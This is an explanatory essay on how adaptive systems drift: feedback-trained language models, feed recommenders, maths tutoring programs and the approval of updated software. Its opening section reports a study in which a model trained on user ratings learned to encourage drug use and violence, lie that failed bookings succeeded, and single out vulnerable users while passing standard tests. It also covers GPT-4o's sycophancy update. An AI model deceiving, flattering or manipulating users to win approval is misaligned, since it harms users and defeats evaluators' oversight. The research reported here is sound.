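Language models can learn to exploit users even in very short conversations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The researchers repeatedly collected ratings from conversations of one or two exchanges and retrained the model on those ratings, much as an operator might after each release.

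Within a few rounds, the model encouraged people who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and told customers that failed bookings had gone through. When the researchers changed the therapy setting so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved properly with the rest. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

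Mixing safety examples into the training data helped little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better, but not reliably. With the filter in place, the booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking customers out of booking.

Most of this behaviour exploits what users already want. In the setting closest to the argument about changing users, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes the behaviour worse.

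In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that was trained partly on a similar signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive acts. Adding the ratings to the training reward was one of several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

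Before the launch, the new model did well in automated evaluations, and users in a small A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and went ahead because of the users' response. The rollout finished on 25 April. By Sunday the 27th the sycophancy was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

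Users' approval thus counted twice, in the training reward and in the company's decision to launch. The episode is good evidence that selecting for approval can produce flattery. It does not show that the model changed what people wanted, since users may have liked flattery from the start.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would count the loss of trust that flattery eventually causes, as it does with clickbait. But it would also reward the model for users who had come to depend on its praise and were still satisfied a year later.

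## Separating the system's drift from the user's own choices

When dieting clips grow from 10 to 35 per cent of a feed in twelve weeks, as in the earlier example, the change may have begun with the user, with the feed or with both. The platform's log of clips shown and watched could look the same in all three cases. Replaying the user's history through an older model cannot distinguish these cases, because that history consists of reactions to what the system chose earlier.

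Simulations cannot settle the matter either, so researchers have run tests on live platforms and on real people.

### The missing comparison

Early analysts counted clicks on recommendations and credited recommenders with roughly 10 to 30 per cent of a site's activity. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) explains why this is probably too high. A recommender causes a visit to a product's page only if the visit would not have happened otherwise. Someone shopping for winter gloves on Amazon may click on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway.

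The same reasoning applies to a feed. Let $Y(b,s)$ be the share of dieting clips in week 12 for a user with behaviour $b$ on system $s$. Here $b$ covers how the user would react to any clip, including clips the feed never showed. The effect of the system is then

$$Y(b,s_1) - Y(b,s_0),$$

and the effect of the user is the difference that a change in $b$ makes on the same system. Nobody can observe both terms for one person. Someone also has to choose the comparison system $s_0$, which could be a chronological feed, random clips or last year's model, and each choice may give a different answer.

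The formula also assumes that $b$ stays constant. If weeks of dieting clips have made the user more interested in them, the system has changed $b$ and is partly responsible for what looks like the user's own choice.

Researchers use three designs to approximate the missing term.

| Design | What stays the same | What researchers vary | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | A rule for reacting to posts | The topic, the profile or the type of feed | Whether people react like this, or change |
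| Paired accounts | The history up to a chosen point | Whether the account goes on following the user | How the user came to have that history |
| Randomised experiments | The average make-up of the groups | The feed each group gets | How much of the effect came through the system's later choices |

### Test accounts on TikTok and X

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) ran 64 accounts in September 2025 and four more in January 2026, all with American locations. Each account searched for a topic, watched 25 videos about it, and then scrolled the "For You" page for about an hour a day for up to 15 days. A language model checked each video's description and transcript against the account's interests. The account watched matching videos in full, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest after a second or two.

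Half of the September accounts started with a single contested topic but also watched any cooking videos that came up. The eight accounts interested in US politics received 5,117 videos about it, compared with 735 for the eight flat-earth accounts, 126 for vaccines and 6 for climate change. Politics soon filled 60 to 80 per cent of the feed and stayed at that level. Flat-earth videos increased at first, but cooking videos overtook them after about five days.

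All these accounts followed the same kind of rule, so the differences between topics must come from TikTok's ranking or its stock of videos. Pecher and colleagues doubt that the stock explains all of the differences, because hashtags about vaccines are about as popular as those about US politics. The spread of cooking is harder to attribute because the accounts had instructions to watch cooking videos, and each one they watched made TikTok more likely to send more. A fixed rule keeps the user from changing but does not remove this feedback loop.

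Accounts that followed one side of US politics mostly received videos from that side, with no drift towards either side. Four accounts that watched both sides received mostly left-leaning videos, and the left-leaning share rose from about 85 to 90 per cent over nine days. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the news may be responsible. Four accounts are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

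*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of X in which GPT-4o chose the actions of 1,120 accounts, each with one of 14 invented personalities. For 24 days from the 2024 presidential election, each account browsed both the algorithmic "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. Toxic posts made up 3.9 per cent of the chronological feed and were 39 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed, where right-leaning posts were also 23 per cent more common. There was no clear difference for left-leaning posts.

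The results behind these averages differed by political leaning. Toxic posts were 80 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed for left-leaning personalities, but there was no significant difference for right-leaning ones. Only "For You" includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so the figures measure the whole effect of changing feeds, of which ranking is one part. They also compare two systems over the same period, so they do not show whether either one drifted.

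Morosini and colleagues also varied the displayed age, gender or location of some accounts with the same personality. Averaged over all personalities, this made little difference. Of 252 separate estimates, 26 were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. They pointed in different directions, so an audit that tested only the average user would have missed them.

### Accounts that stop following the user

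Paired accounts can start from a real person's history. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from a panel of American desktop users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four YouTube accounts watched the same first 60 videos. One account then watched the person's next 60, while the other three followed recommendations. Of these three, one chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar, and one chose a random video from the homepage.

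On average, the accounts that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the account that copied the person. The gap was small for centrists and large for the heaviest far-right viewers. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened it by 0.002 to 0.003 points on the researchers' partisanship scale, so twenty extra videos widened it by 0.04 to 0.06, at least half the standard deviation between videos (0.08).

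Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences. Their experiment is good evidence that YouTube's recommender in early 2023 did not, on average, push partisan viewers further than they went themselves. It is weaker evidence about where their preferences came from. The people in the panel had chosen their videos with YouTube's recommendations on the screen, so the automated account that copied their choices also copied some of the recommender's influence. An automated account also cannot develop preferences, so the experiment could not test whether watching recommended videos changes a person's tastes.

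A second experiment measured how quickly recommendations adjusted when a user's viewing changed. An account played 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist's. Far-right recommendations disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos after the switch, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. Extending the far-right history to 120 videos slowed the homepage's adjustment further but did not affect the sidebar's.

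*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) applies the paired design to TikTok. Its method duplicates an account's history exactly by imitating the network traffic the account sends. TikTok treated the copies alike, so if one copy marks a video "not interested" and the other doesn't, any systematic difference between their later feeds must come from that action. Neither a log nor an ordinary test account can isolate the effect of a single choice like this.

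### Experiments on real people

Only experiments with people can show whether a feed changes what its users think or want. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. In three of them, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. Each time, some people were offered two videos from each side, while others were offered three from the side of the video they had just watched and one from the other.

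The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they made liberals' choices 6 percentage points more liberal and conservatives' choices 12 points less liberal. Picking at random from the slanted lists would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so availability alone could explain the conservatives' result. Opinions hardly moved. The few significant effects were at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. The choice of opening video did shift moderates' opinions, so the method was probably not too insensitive.

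Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, and Liu and colleagues stress that they cannot rule out effects of longer exposure. The recommendations came from a fixed network of videos and did not adapt to the viewer, so the experiment tested slanted recommendations without the feedback loop in which a system learns from a user's choices.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested a longer exposure on the real platform. In summer 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Since 24 per cent had already been using the chronological feed, the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

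| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02, not significant |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01, not significant |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | no effect | no effect |

The lack of an effect from switching off is not due to a small sample. The group that switched off was about three times as large as the other, and its estimate for political views is precise enough to rule out a reversal of 0.12.

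Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, some users followed them, and the activists' posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. For a subgroup who let a browser extension record their feeds, the researchers compared the chronological feeds people would have seen at the end of the seven-week study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent those weeks with the algorithm than for those who had not. A chronological feed does no ranking, so the extra posts must have resulted from users' own decisions to follow accounts, which the algorithm had prompted.

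Another explanation is that people who actively choose a chronological feed react differently to an algorithm than other users do. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not change the result, but the researchers acknowledge that unrecorded traits could still matter.

### When the system learns from the experiment

In each of these experiments, the researchers changed the feed and observed how users behaved. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) also tracked what the system did next. In 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform ran a week-long campaign in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. For a random tenth of users, the platform ranked these clips higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Among the 200,000 users analysed, late-night use in the treated group was 14.75 per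 cent higher than in the control group during the campaign, and still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks after it ended.

Luo and colleagues break down viewing into what the system supplied and how users responded:

$$\text{clips played} = \text{clips recommended} \times \text{share of those played}.$$

The system recommended more of the categories that celebrity fans tend to watch, such as games and anime, and users played a larger share of what it recommended in almost every category. The researchers infer that the system learned about tastes it had underestimated from people's reactions to the celebrity clips.

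That explanation is plausible, but the recorded drift is very small. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the published changes in category shares add up to a distance of about 0.004 between the two groups' average feeds, or one clip in 250. Only 18 per cent of the treated users received a reminder, against 2 per cent of the control group. If the whole effect came through the reminders, the distance for users who saw one only because of the campaign would be about 0.025. The researchers did not measure changes within categories, which may have been larger. The ranking also depends on the time of day, so people who stayed up later may have received a different mix even if the system had learned nothing.

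Randomised experiments on adaptive systems can underestimate the treatment's effect because both groups' reactions train the same model, so the control group's feeds may shift in the same direction as the treatment group's. Luo and colleagues expect this bias to be limited in their experiment because only a tenth of users received the treatment.

### Why the findings differ

The YouTube study attributes most of what users watch to their own preferences, whereas the X experiment finds that the algorithm changes whom they follow. Both results can be right. If researchers copied the histories of people who had used X's algorithm for seven weeks into accounts that only follow recommendations, they could then compare those accounts with the people. The conservative activists these people had begun to follow would count as their own preference, because the comparison starts after the algorithm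 has had its effect. User choice may explain most of the narrowing from that point on, even if the system helped to form that choice.

Duration matters for the same reason. A feed can change within a day, as TikTok's did for the politics accounts, and people shown a different list will immediately pick different videos. Following new accounts and seeing their posts day after day takes longer. A 23-minute session can therefore detect changes in the feed and in what people pick from it, but hardly the effects of following new accounts. Most experiments also start with people who have already used an algorithmic feed for years. When researchers working with Meta switched Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 election, they found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found the same on X when they switched the algorithm off, so the Meta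 result does not show that these algorithms never had an effect.

Measuring a different outcome can also reverse a conclusion. On X, partisanship stayed the same while views on current events changed. In a simulation, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) finds that a chronological feed makes a political debate less segregated. A survey of individual attitudes would miss this effect because it occurs across the whole network. Hostility may respond to different changes than opinions do. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain about an experiment that re-ranked posts on X during the 2024 election says that changing the ideological mix often does little, whereas changing people's exposure to animosity has measurable effects.

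### When the ranking model is replaced

Some studies may disagree because they examined different versions of a platform. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 and said this cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70 per cent. Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their findings to the period since then because nobody outside the company can recreate the earlier system to test it.

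Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, tried to repeat test-account studies more than three years after the originals. In the earlier work, following an account had influenced recommendations most. In early 2025, the strongest influence was how long a test account watched a video. TikTok's ranking may have changed, but its website had changed too, and the follow button no longer seemed to work even for ordinary users. Data the researchers requested from TikTok suggested that the recommender sometimes ignored likes and follows from their test accounts. An auditor who assumed the buttons worked could easily have mistaken a fault in the test for a change in the algorithm.

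Mosnar and colleagues also found that measuring personalisation differently could produce completely different results from the same data. To tell whether a platform has changed, researchers therefore have to repeat the test with the same measure and check that the platform still registers the actions the test depends on.

The evidence on X is more consistent. The 2023 experiment and the 2024 study of test accounts used different methods, and both found that the algorithmic feed favoured conservative posts. X has since moved to a ranking model adapted from Grok-1, and neither study can show how that model behaves. But the old model's effects on users may persist. Someone who followed an activist in 2023 because of the algorithm may still follow that account, and the new model learns from what that person reads today.

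## Drift in programs that teach

A maths program is meant to change its pupils, whereas a feed can serve someone well for years without changing what they like. If the program sets a pupil the same exercises in May as in September, either the pupil has learned nothing or the program has failed to register the learning. A distance of 0 from the starting point, which might reassure someone overseeing a feed, is a bad sign in a teaching program.

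Some questions about drift are also easier to answer for teaching programs than for feeds. Researchers struggle to establish what a feed's users would want without the feed, but a school can test pupils on paper, without the program, and compare their marks with the program's estimates. This can show whether pupils are getting harder work because they know more or for another reason, such as an outdated learner model, data distorted by the program's own choices, or a change the vendor made to the product.

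### Learner models that age

Education researchers call a model's gradual loss of accuracy "detector rot". The name comes from work on software that detects pupils gaming a teaching program, for instance by clicking through hints until the answer appears. Lee, Croteau and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Tracing Over Time*, looked for the same decay in Bayesian knowledge tracing, the method that let a pupil move on after two correct answers in the earlier example. Using four school years of records from ASSISTments, an American maths platform, they fitted the model on one year and tested it on the others. They measured its performance by AUC, which here reflects how well the model predicts which answers will be correct.

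On answers from 2021–22, a model fitted one year earlier scored 0.734, one fitted two years earlier 0.714, and one fitted three years earlier 0.678. Much of the last drop is probably due to the oldest model's small dataset, from only 4,425 pupils, rather than its age, because that model did badly on every year, including the one right after its own. Lee and colleagues judged the method fairly stable from year to year and found a clearer effect from the pandemic. On answers given after American schools closed in March 2020, a model fitted on earlier data scored 0.727 and one fitted on later data 0.749.

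A follow-up study, *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025), covered five school years up to 2023–24 and added newer kinds of model. The table gives the best-fitting straight line for each model's scores.

| Model | What it uses | AUC when new | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | Four or five numbers per skill | 0.842 | 0.010 |
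| Performance factors analysis | Counts of right and wrong answers | 0.729 | 0.015 |
| Deep knowledge tracing | A neural network reading answers in order | 0.743 | 0.020 |
| Attention model, by skill | A network that weighs all past answers | 0.879 | 0.028 |
| Attention model, by exercise | The same, with each exercise separate | 0.921 | 0.049 |

On these lines, the most accurate model loses its lead over Bayesian knowledge tracing, the oldest method, after about two years. Model size alone does not explain the difference, because deep knowledge tracing has nearly three times as many parameters as the skill-level attention model yet declines more slowly. Lee and colleagues suspect, but did not directly test, that attention models learn long-range patterns in one year's sequence of topics that stop holding when the curriculum changes.

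The platform's users also changed. It had 437,500 pupils in 2020–21 and 50,896 three years later, and the share of correct answers fell from 73 to 66 per cent over the five years. The models may therefore have lost accuracy because the pupils were different, rather than because pupils now learn differently.

AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so it can also miss the kind of error that matters most in a classroom. If every estimate rose slightly, the AUC would stay the same, but more pupils would clear the 0.95 threshold. The 2025 study also measured log loss, which penalises misplaced confidence, and it too got worse for every model.

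Platforms commonly refit the model at the start of a school year to correct for drift. But a refit can lead the program to treat a pupil differently from an earlier pupil who gave the same answers. Without the refit, the program would treat both pupils alike but make more errors. The refit also uses data from exercises that the program itself chose.

### Data that the program has shaped

A program that stops giving pupils exercises on a skill once they have mastered it also stops collecting data on them. By the tenth exercise, most pupils left in the records are still struggling. The average error rate may therefore hardly fall between exercises, even if every pupil is improving. Pelánek, Řihák and Papoušek (2016) call this mastery attrition bias in *Impact of Data Collection on Interpretation and Evaluation of Student Models*.

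To show its effect on a refit, they generated answers from simulated pupils who followed Bayesian knowledge tracing exactly, then fitted the same model to those answers. In one run every pupil answered 20 questions. In the other, pupils left after three correct answers in a row.

| | True value | Fitted, 20 answers each | Fitted, pupils leave after three correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the skill at the start | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
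| Learns it during one exercise | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Slip rate | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Guess rate | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

A program using the true values would need four correct answers in a row before its estimate of the chance that the pupil knows the skill reached 0.95. With the values in the last column, it would need only two, and its estimate would then be 0.98 when the true figure is 0.79. Even after a long run of nothing but wrong answers, the estimate would still be about 0.59, and two correct answers would be enough for the pupil to pass.

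Early leavers are probably not the only cause of such extreme values. In theory, with plenty of data, a stopping rule that depends only on recorded answers should not bias a standard maximum-likelihood fit. The distorted values also describe the data poorly. They imply that 8 per cent of pupils get their first three answers right, while the true values imply 21 per cent. An operator could catch a fit this bad before release by comparing its predictions with the records.

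The check can go wrong, however, if it uses only the end of each pupil's record, as some researchers have done. Pelánek and colleagues imagine pupils who answer at random. Since the program releases them only after three correct answers, their last answers are mostly correct. On those answers, a model that predicts 70 per cent success will score better than one that predicts 50 per cent, the correct figure.

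Choosing exercises to suit each pupil causes a related problem. Researchers randomly assigned users of an online geography program to versions that picked the places and the wrong answer options either adaptively or at random, and collected at least 200,000 answers from each version. Answers from the more adaptive versions were harder to predict, and sophisticated models had a smaller advantage over crude ones in predicting them. Adaptive programs choose questions to keep the success rate about the same, so a model that always predicts the average does nearly as well as a good one. A vendor comparing models on such data might conclude that the choice of model hardly matters, although each model would have set pupils different questions.

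Some mistakes do not show up in a program's data. If a program wrongly requires pupils to master fractions before decimals, it never offers decimals to a pupil who is weak at fractions. It therefore never records the answers that would prove the requirement wrong, so refitting on its data cannot correct the mistake. Pelánek and colleagues recommend choosing some exercises at random from a sensible range, which they think pupils would hardly notice.

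### Updates that schools do not hear about

Vendors also change their programs by adding features, many of which now use generative AI. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026) surveys ten American vendors: four large publishers, three mid-sized ones and three digital-first companies. EdReports, a non-profit that reviews teaching materials, used only information the vendors had made public. All ten present their AI as supporting teachers rather than replacing them, but only one cites outside evidence that its AI tool improves students' results. Vendors more often cite research on the older product, much of it done before they added the AI. Some print those older results on the page that advertises the AI version.

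Many vendors do not name the model behind a feature. Their product pages tend to imply that they built it, though their privacy policies sometimes show that they licensed it. When the model is licensed, the school depends on the model's supplier as well as the vendor, since the supplier may be able to replace the model without the vendor changing anything.

When an AI feature drafts worksheets, the teacher can read them and catch bad results before handing them out. But if the feature tutors pupils or adjusts the difficulty as they work, its output reaches them before the teacher sees it.

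EdReports tested no products and looked at public documents only once, so it could not show how often a product changes. The evidence for unannounced changes comes from interviews in Apfel's *Study* (2026), an article about the survey on the news site EdSurge. Matt Moyer, the principal of a Pennsylvania elementary school, says that some tools his school already used had built-in AI that nobody had told the school about. Jean-Claude Brizard, who heads the education non-profit Digital Promise, warns of a worst case in which "quality assurance at adoption no longer guarantees quality at instruction". Neither the article nor the survey counts how often this happens.

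Schools also have less independent help judging updated products than they used to. Common Sense Media had rated more than 2,800 education products for their learning potential, but according to EdReports, it paused those reviews in January 2026 to assess the risks that AI products pose to children.

### When pupils hand the work over

A program that never changes can still become worse for a pupil who starts to use it differently. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model a learner who does some tasks alone and hands the rest to an AI system. Skill, $S$, determines how well the learner works alone, and reliance, $R$, is the share of tasks handed over. Both vary over time between 0 and 1, while the AI's skill, $A$, stays fixed.

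Skill changes at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = S(1-S)\,\big[(1-R)(1-S) - \Delta R S\big].$$

The first term in the square brackets is learning from practice, which grows with the share of tasks the learner does alone and with the room left for improvement. The second term is forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks handed over, and $\Delta$ sets its strength. The factor in front keeps skill between 0 and 1.

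Reliance changes at the rate

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \kappa R(1-R)\,\big[(1-S)^2 - (1-A)^2\big].$$

The two squared terms are the average errors of the learner and the AI. Reliance rises while the AI's error is smaller and falls once the learner's is smaller. The parameter $\kappa$ sets how fast reliance changes.

If a teacher held reliance at a fixed level $R$, skill would settle at $(1-R)/(1-R+\Delta R)$ wherever it started. With $\Delta = 2$, handing over 30 per cent of tasks would lead to a skill of 0.54. When reliance responds to results, the learner ends up with either full skill and no reliance or no skill and full reliance, depending on where they start.

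The table compares three learners who all start with a skill of 0.40, using the paper's standard settings ($A = 0.5$, $\kappa = 3$, $\Delta = 2$).

| Tasks handed over at the start | Average error at the start | Skill in the end | Average error in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.360 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.338 | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.327 | 0 | 0.25 |

The learner who starts by handing over 30 per cent has the best results at first but the worst in the end. This learner's skill rises for a while, but so does reliance, which leaves less and less practice. Skill peaks at about 0.43, below the AI's 0.5, and then falls as forgetting outweighs learning. The learner who starts at 20 per cent reaches a skill above 0.5 and then hands over less and less.

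Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI's skill enlarges the range of starting points from which learners end up with low skill. If the AI's skill were 0.6, for example, the learner who started at 20 per cent would lose the skill as well. In their simulations, a more skilled AI can also greatly prolong the period in which using it seems beneficial.

They present the model as qualitative and have not fitted it to real learners. The fall to zero comes from assuming that a skill nobody practises disappears completely. If learners pick something up by studying the AI's answers, the low end point lies above zero. The model also assumes that learners respond only to their results, whereas a pupil facing an exam without AI has a reason to practise anyway. It hardly applies to a program that only picks exercises and leaves all the answering to the pupil. It fits better with chatbots and with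 hint buttons that give the answer away.

### Results with the tool and without it

To find out whether real students lose skill in this way, researchers have to test them without the AI. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review published in November, collected 52 papers with strong causal evidence on AI in education, 42 of them about tools for students. Some of the studies it describes measured students' results both with the AI and without it.

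| Students | With the tool | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian undergraduates preparing a presentation | Finished faster | Did worse on a surprise test of the concepts |
| Canadian beginners generating whole coding solutions | Did well on the task | Showed little understanding of the solution |
| US college students drafting essays | Wrote better essays | Wrote no better on a later essay |

All of these students used AI to produce work. In two studies, including the one behind the essay result, US college students who used general chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on tests taken without AI. But several other studies of tools that explain or guide found no benefit over ordinary materials. How students use AI may explain the contrast, but the studies also differ in tools, tasks and students. The essay result comes from an exploratory analysis, which cannot show that the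 type of use caused the difference.

Another study in the review shows how outside chatbots can undermine an adaptive program. After ChatGPT's release, students on an American maths platform spent less time on text practice problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. In supervised tests, they then did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. If chatbots supplied some of the practice answers, the guess rate on text problems effectively rose, as in the earlier refitting example.

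The evidence covers only short periods. Some American studies found that gains lasted between three days and a week, while another, in schools, found no significant overall gain on a delayed test. Walker and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet shown whether gains last longer. The studies of students who had AI produce their work fit the early part of Huang and Vishnoi's account, in which results improve while practice shrinks, but they are too short to show whether learners with similar starting points diverge over months. Most of the newly added studies also took place outside schools, mainly in universities.

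There is less evidence on teachers. In one new study, a support chatbot for teachers lowered achievement among the students of lower-performing teachers. Walker and colleagues suggest that judging and adapting the chatbot's advice may take expertise. We can't tell from the study whether teachers who use such tools lose expertise.

The review's November update covers only generative AI, so it leaves out much of the older software that adjusts the difficulty of exercises. In *Effectiveness of adaptive versus non-adaptive intelligent tutoring systems in early primary mathematics*, Sibley, Berner and Schmalfeldt (2026) tested that feature alone with 132 second-graders. Two versions of a maths program had the same content, feedback and hints, but only one adapted the difficulty to the child. The researchers found no significant difference in learning, mental effort or enjoyment after a 30-minute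 session.

This comparison is cleaner than most, because earlier studies often changed several features at once. But it is small, and if the groups were about equal in size, it could reliably detect only a difference of roughly half a standard deviation or more, or somewhat less with the help of the pre-test. Half an hour also gives a program little history to adapt to. The result is evidence against a large, immediate benefit from adaptive difficulty, but the result could be different after a year of use.

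*Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), from Accelerate, a non-profit that funds education research, announces longer, independent evaluations of AI tools. The evaluations followed about 21,000 students in fourteen American states during the 2025–26 school year, and they compare students who used a tool with similar students who did not. In September, Accelerate promised to publish all the results over the following months, including disappointing ones. The results will describe the tools as they were during that school year, so a vendor that has since replaced the model cannot assume they still apply.

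### Who decides in the classroom

Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026), in *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, propose the Agency Allocation Framework to describe how control is divided between pupils, teachers, institutions and software. The framework treats agency as authority over particular decisions. It describes each decision by who can start, veto or override it, what options and information the person choosing has, what evidence supports the choice, and how long the consequences take to appear.

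The framework was developed because researchers often infer agency from engagement, such as clicks and time on tasks. A pupil who works busily through recommended exercises looks independent, but the software may have excluded every other exercise. Engagement can also stay high while pupils lose the ability to plan their own work, and this loss shows only when the support stops.

The table applies part of the framework to an invented maths program whose teachers can override single choices.

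| Decision | Who starts it | Who can stop it | When the effects appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next exercise | Program | Teacher | Within minutes |
| Moving on to a new skill | Program | Teacher | When a later topic builds on it |
| Refit or new mastery threshold | Vendor | Nobody at the school | Over weeks or months |
| New AI feature | Vendor | The school district, if it hears of it | Possibly not until an exam without AI |

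The teacher has authority over the first two decisions but not over the rule that generates them. If a refit raised the requirement from two correct answers to three, the teacher could still move each pupil on by hand, but would have to notice the extra drill and repeat the correction for every pupil and every skill.

Giving pupils more control does not always improve learning. Borchers and colleagues describe an experiment with a course in the programming language Python, in which more choice and better information went with higher motivation and engagement but did not improve learning. The researchers who ran it attributed this to the burden of the extra decisions. The framework does not prescribe how much to automate. It is a proposal based on a review of ten papers from one conference series, and Borchers and colleagues illustrate it with a tutoring example but do not test whether it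 leads to better decisions.

In Apfel's article, Lora Kaiser, who heads a non-profit that studies the market for teaching materials, wants vendors to let schools choose whether to accept each new AI feature, because she regards adding one as a decision about teaching. That would give schools a veto over the last decision in the table. They would have to ask separately for a veto over refits and thresholds, since a vendor can change both without adding a feature.

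## Why an approval does not carry over to later behaviour

A school district might try out a maths program for a term, compare test results, and then sign a three-year contract. By the third year, the vendor may have refitted the learner model twice, lowered the mastery threshold and added a chatbot, none of which the district tested in the trial.

The argument against relying on the trial has three premises:

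1. An approval rests on evidence from a limited period.
2. That evidence supports conclusions about later behaviour only while the system and its surroundings stay the same in the respects that matter.
3. Adaptive systems change in those respects, often without the approver's knowledge.

If the premises hold, the trial will at some point stop supporting the approval, and the approver cannot know in advance when. The program may be better in its third year than in the trial, but the district cannot infer that from the trial.

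### Freezing the system

The simplest response is to forbid changes. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had until then approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. Manufacturers needed a separate review for each update.

Freezing works well for a small enough program. Bayesian knowledge tracing uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so a pupil's first ten answers on a skill can form only 1,024 records, and an approver could run every one of them through the frozen program. Nobody could do this for a feed, because even the small public version of X's model takes a history of 127 items, and any test covers only a tiny fraction of the possible histories. This is why the launch-day posts of the frozen dieting feed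 described earlier revealed so little about its later posts.

Freezing a program does not stop its users from changing, as in the earlier example of pupils who start looking answers up. It also deprives the buyer of the adaptation that made the system attractive. Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who retrained a diagnostic model as patient data accumulated. The original model detected 57 per cent of patients with the condition and correctly cleared 69 per cent of those without it. After 40 rounds of retraining, the model classified about 95 per cent of each group correctly. The gain was large partly because the original had learned from only 20 patients. A mature product would lose less from being frozen, though the learner models tested on American school records did become less accurate each year.

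### Many small steps

A system can become far worse than the version first approved, even if each update is judged not much worse than the one before. Drug researchers call this bio-creep when it happens across a chain of products. The same risk arises if an approver assumes that evidence about one version also counts for a version that differs only slightly. The approver could then compare each update with the previous version and accept any that is not much worse.

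Feng and colleagues studied how this could happen with diagnostic software. They measured a program by its sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one measure and did not worsen the other by more than a set margin. The margin allows many useful trade-offs that a regulator would block by insisting that both measures improve.

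The same test would suit a maths program. Sensitivity would be the share of pupils with a skill whom the program lets move on, and specificity the share of pupils without the skill whom it holds back. Suppose both start at 80 per cent and the margin is 5 points. Each update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next.

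| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Update 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Update 10 | 73.75% | 73.75% | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Update 20 | 67.5% | 67.5% | Acceptable | Unacceptable |

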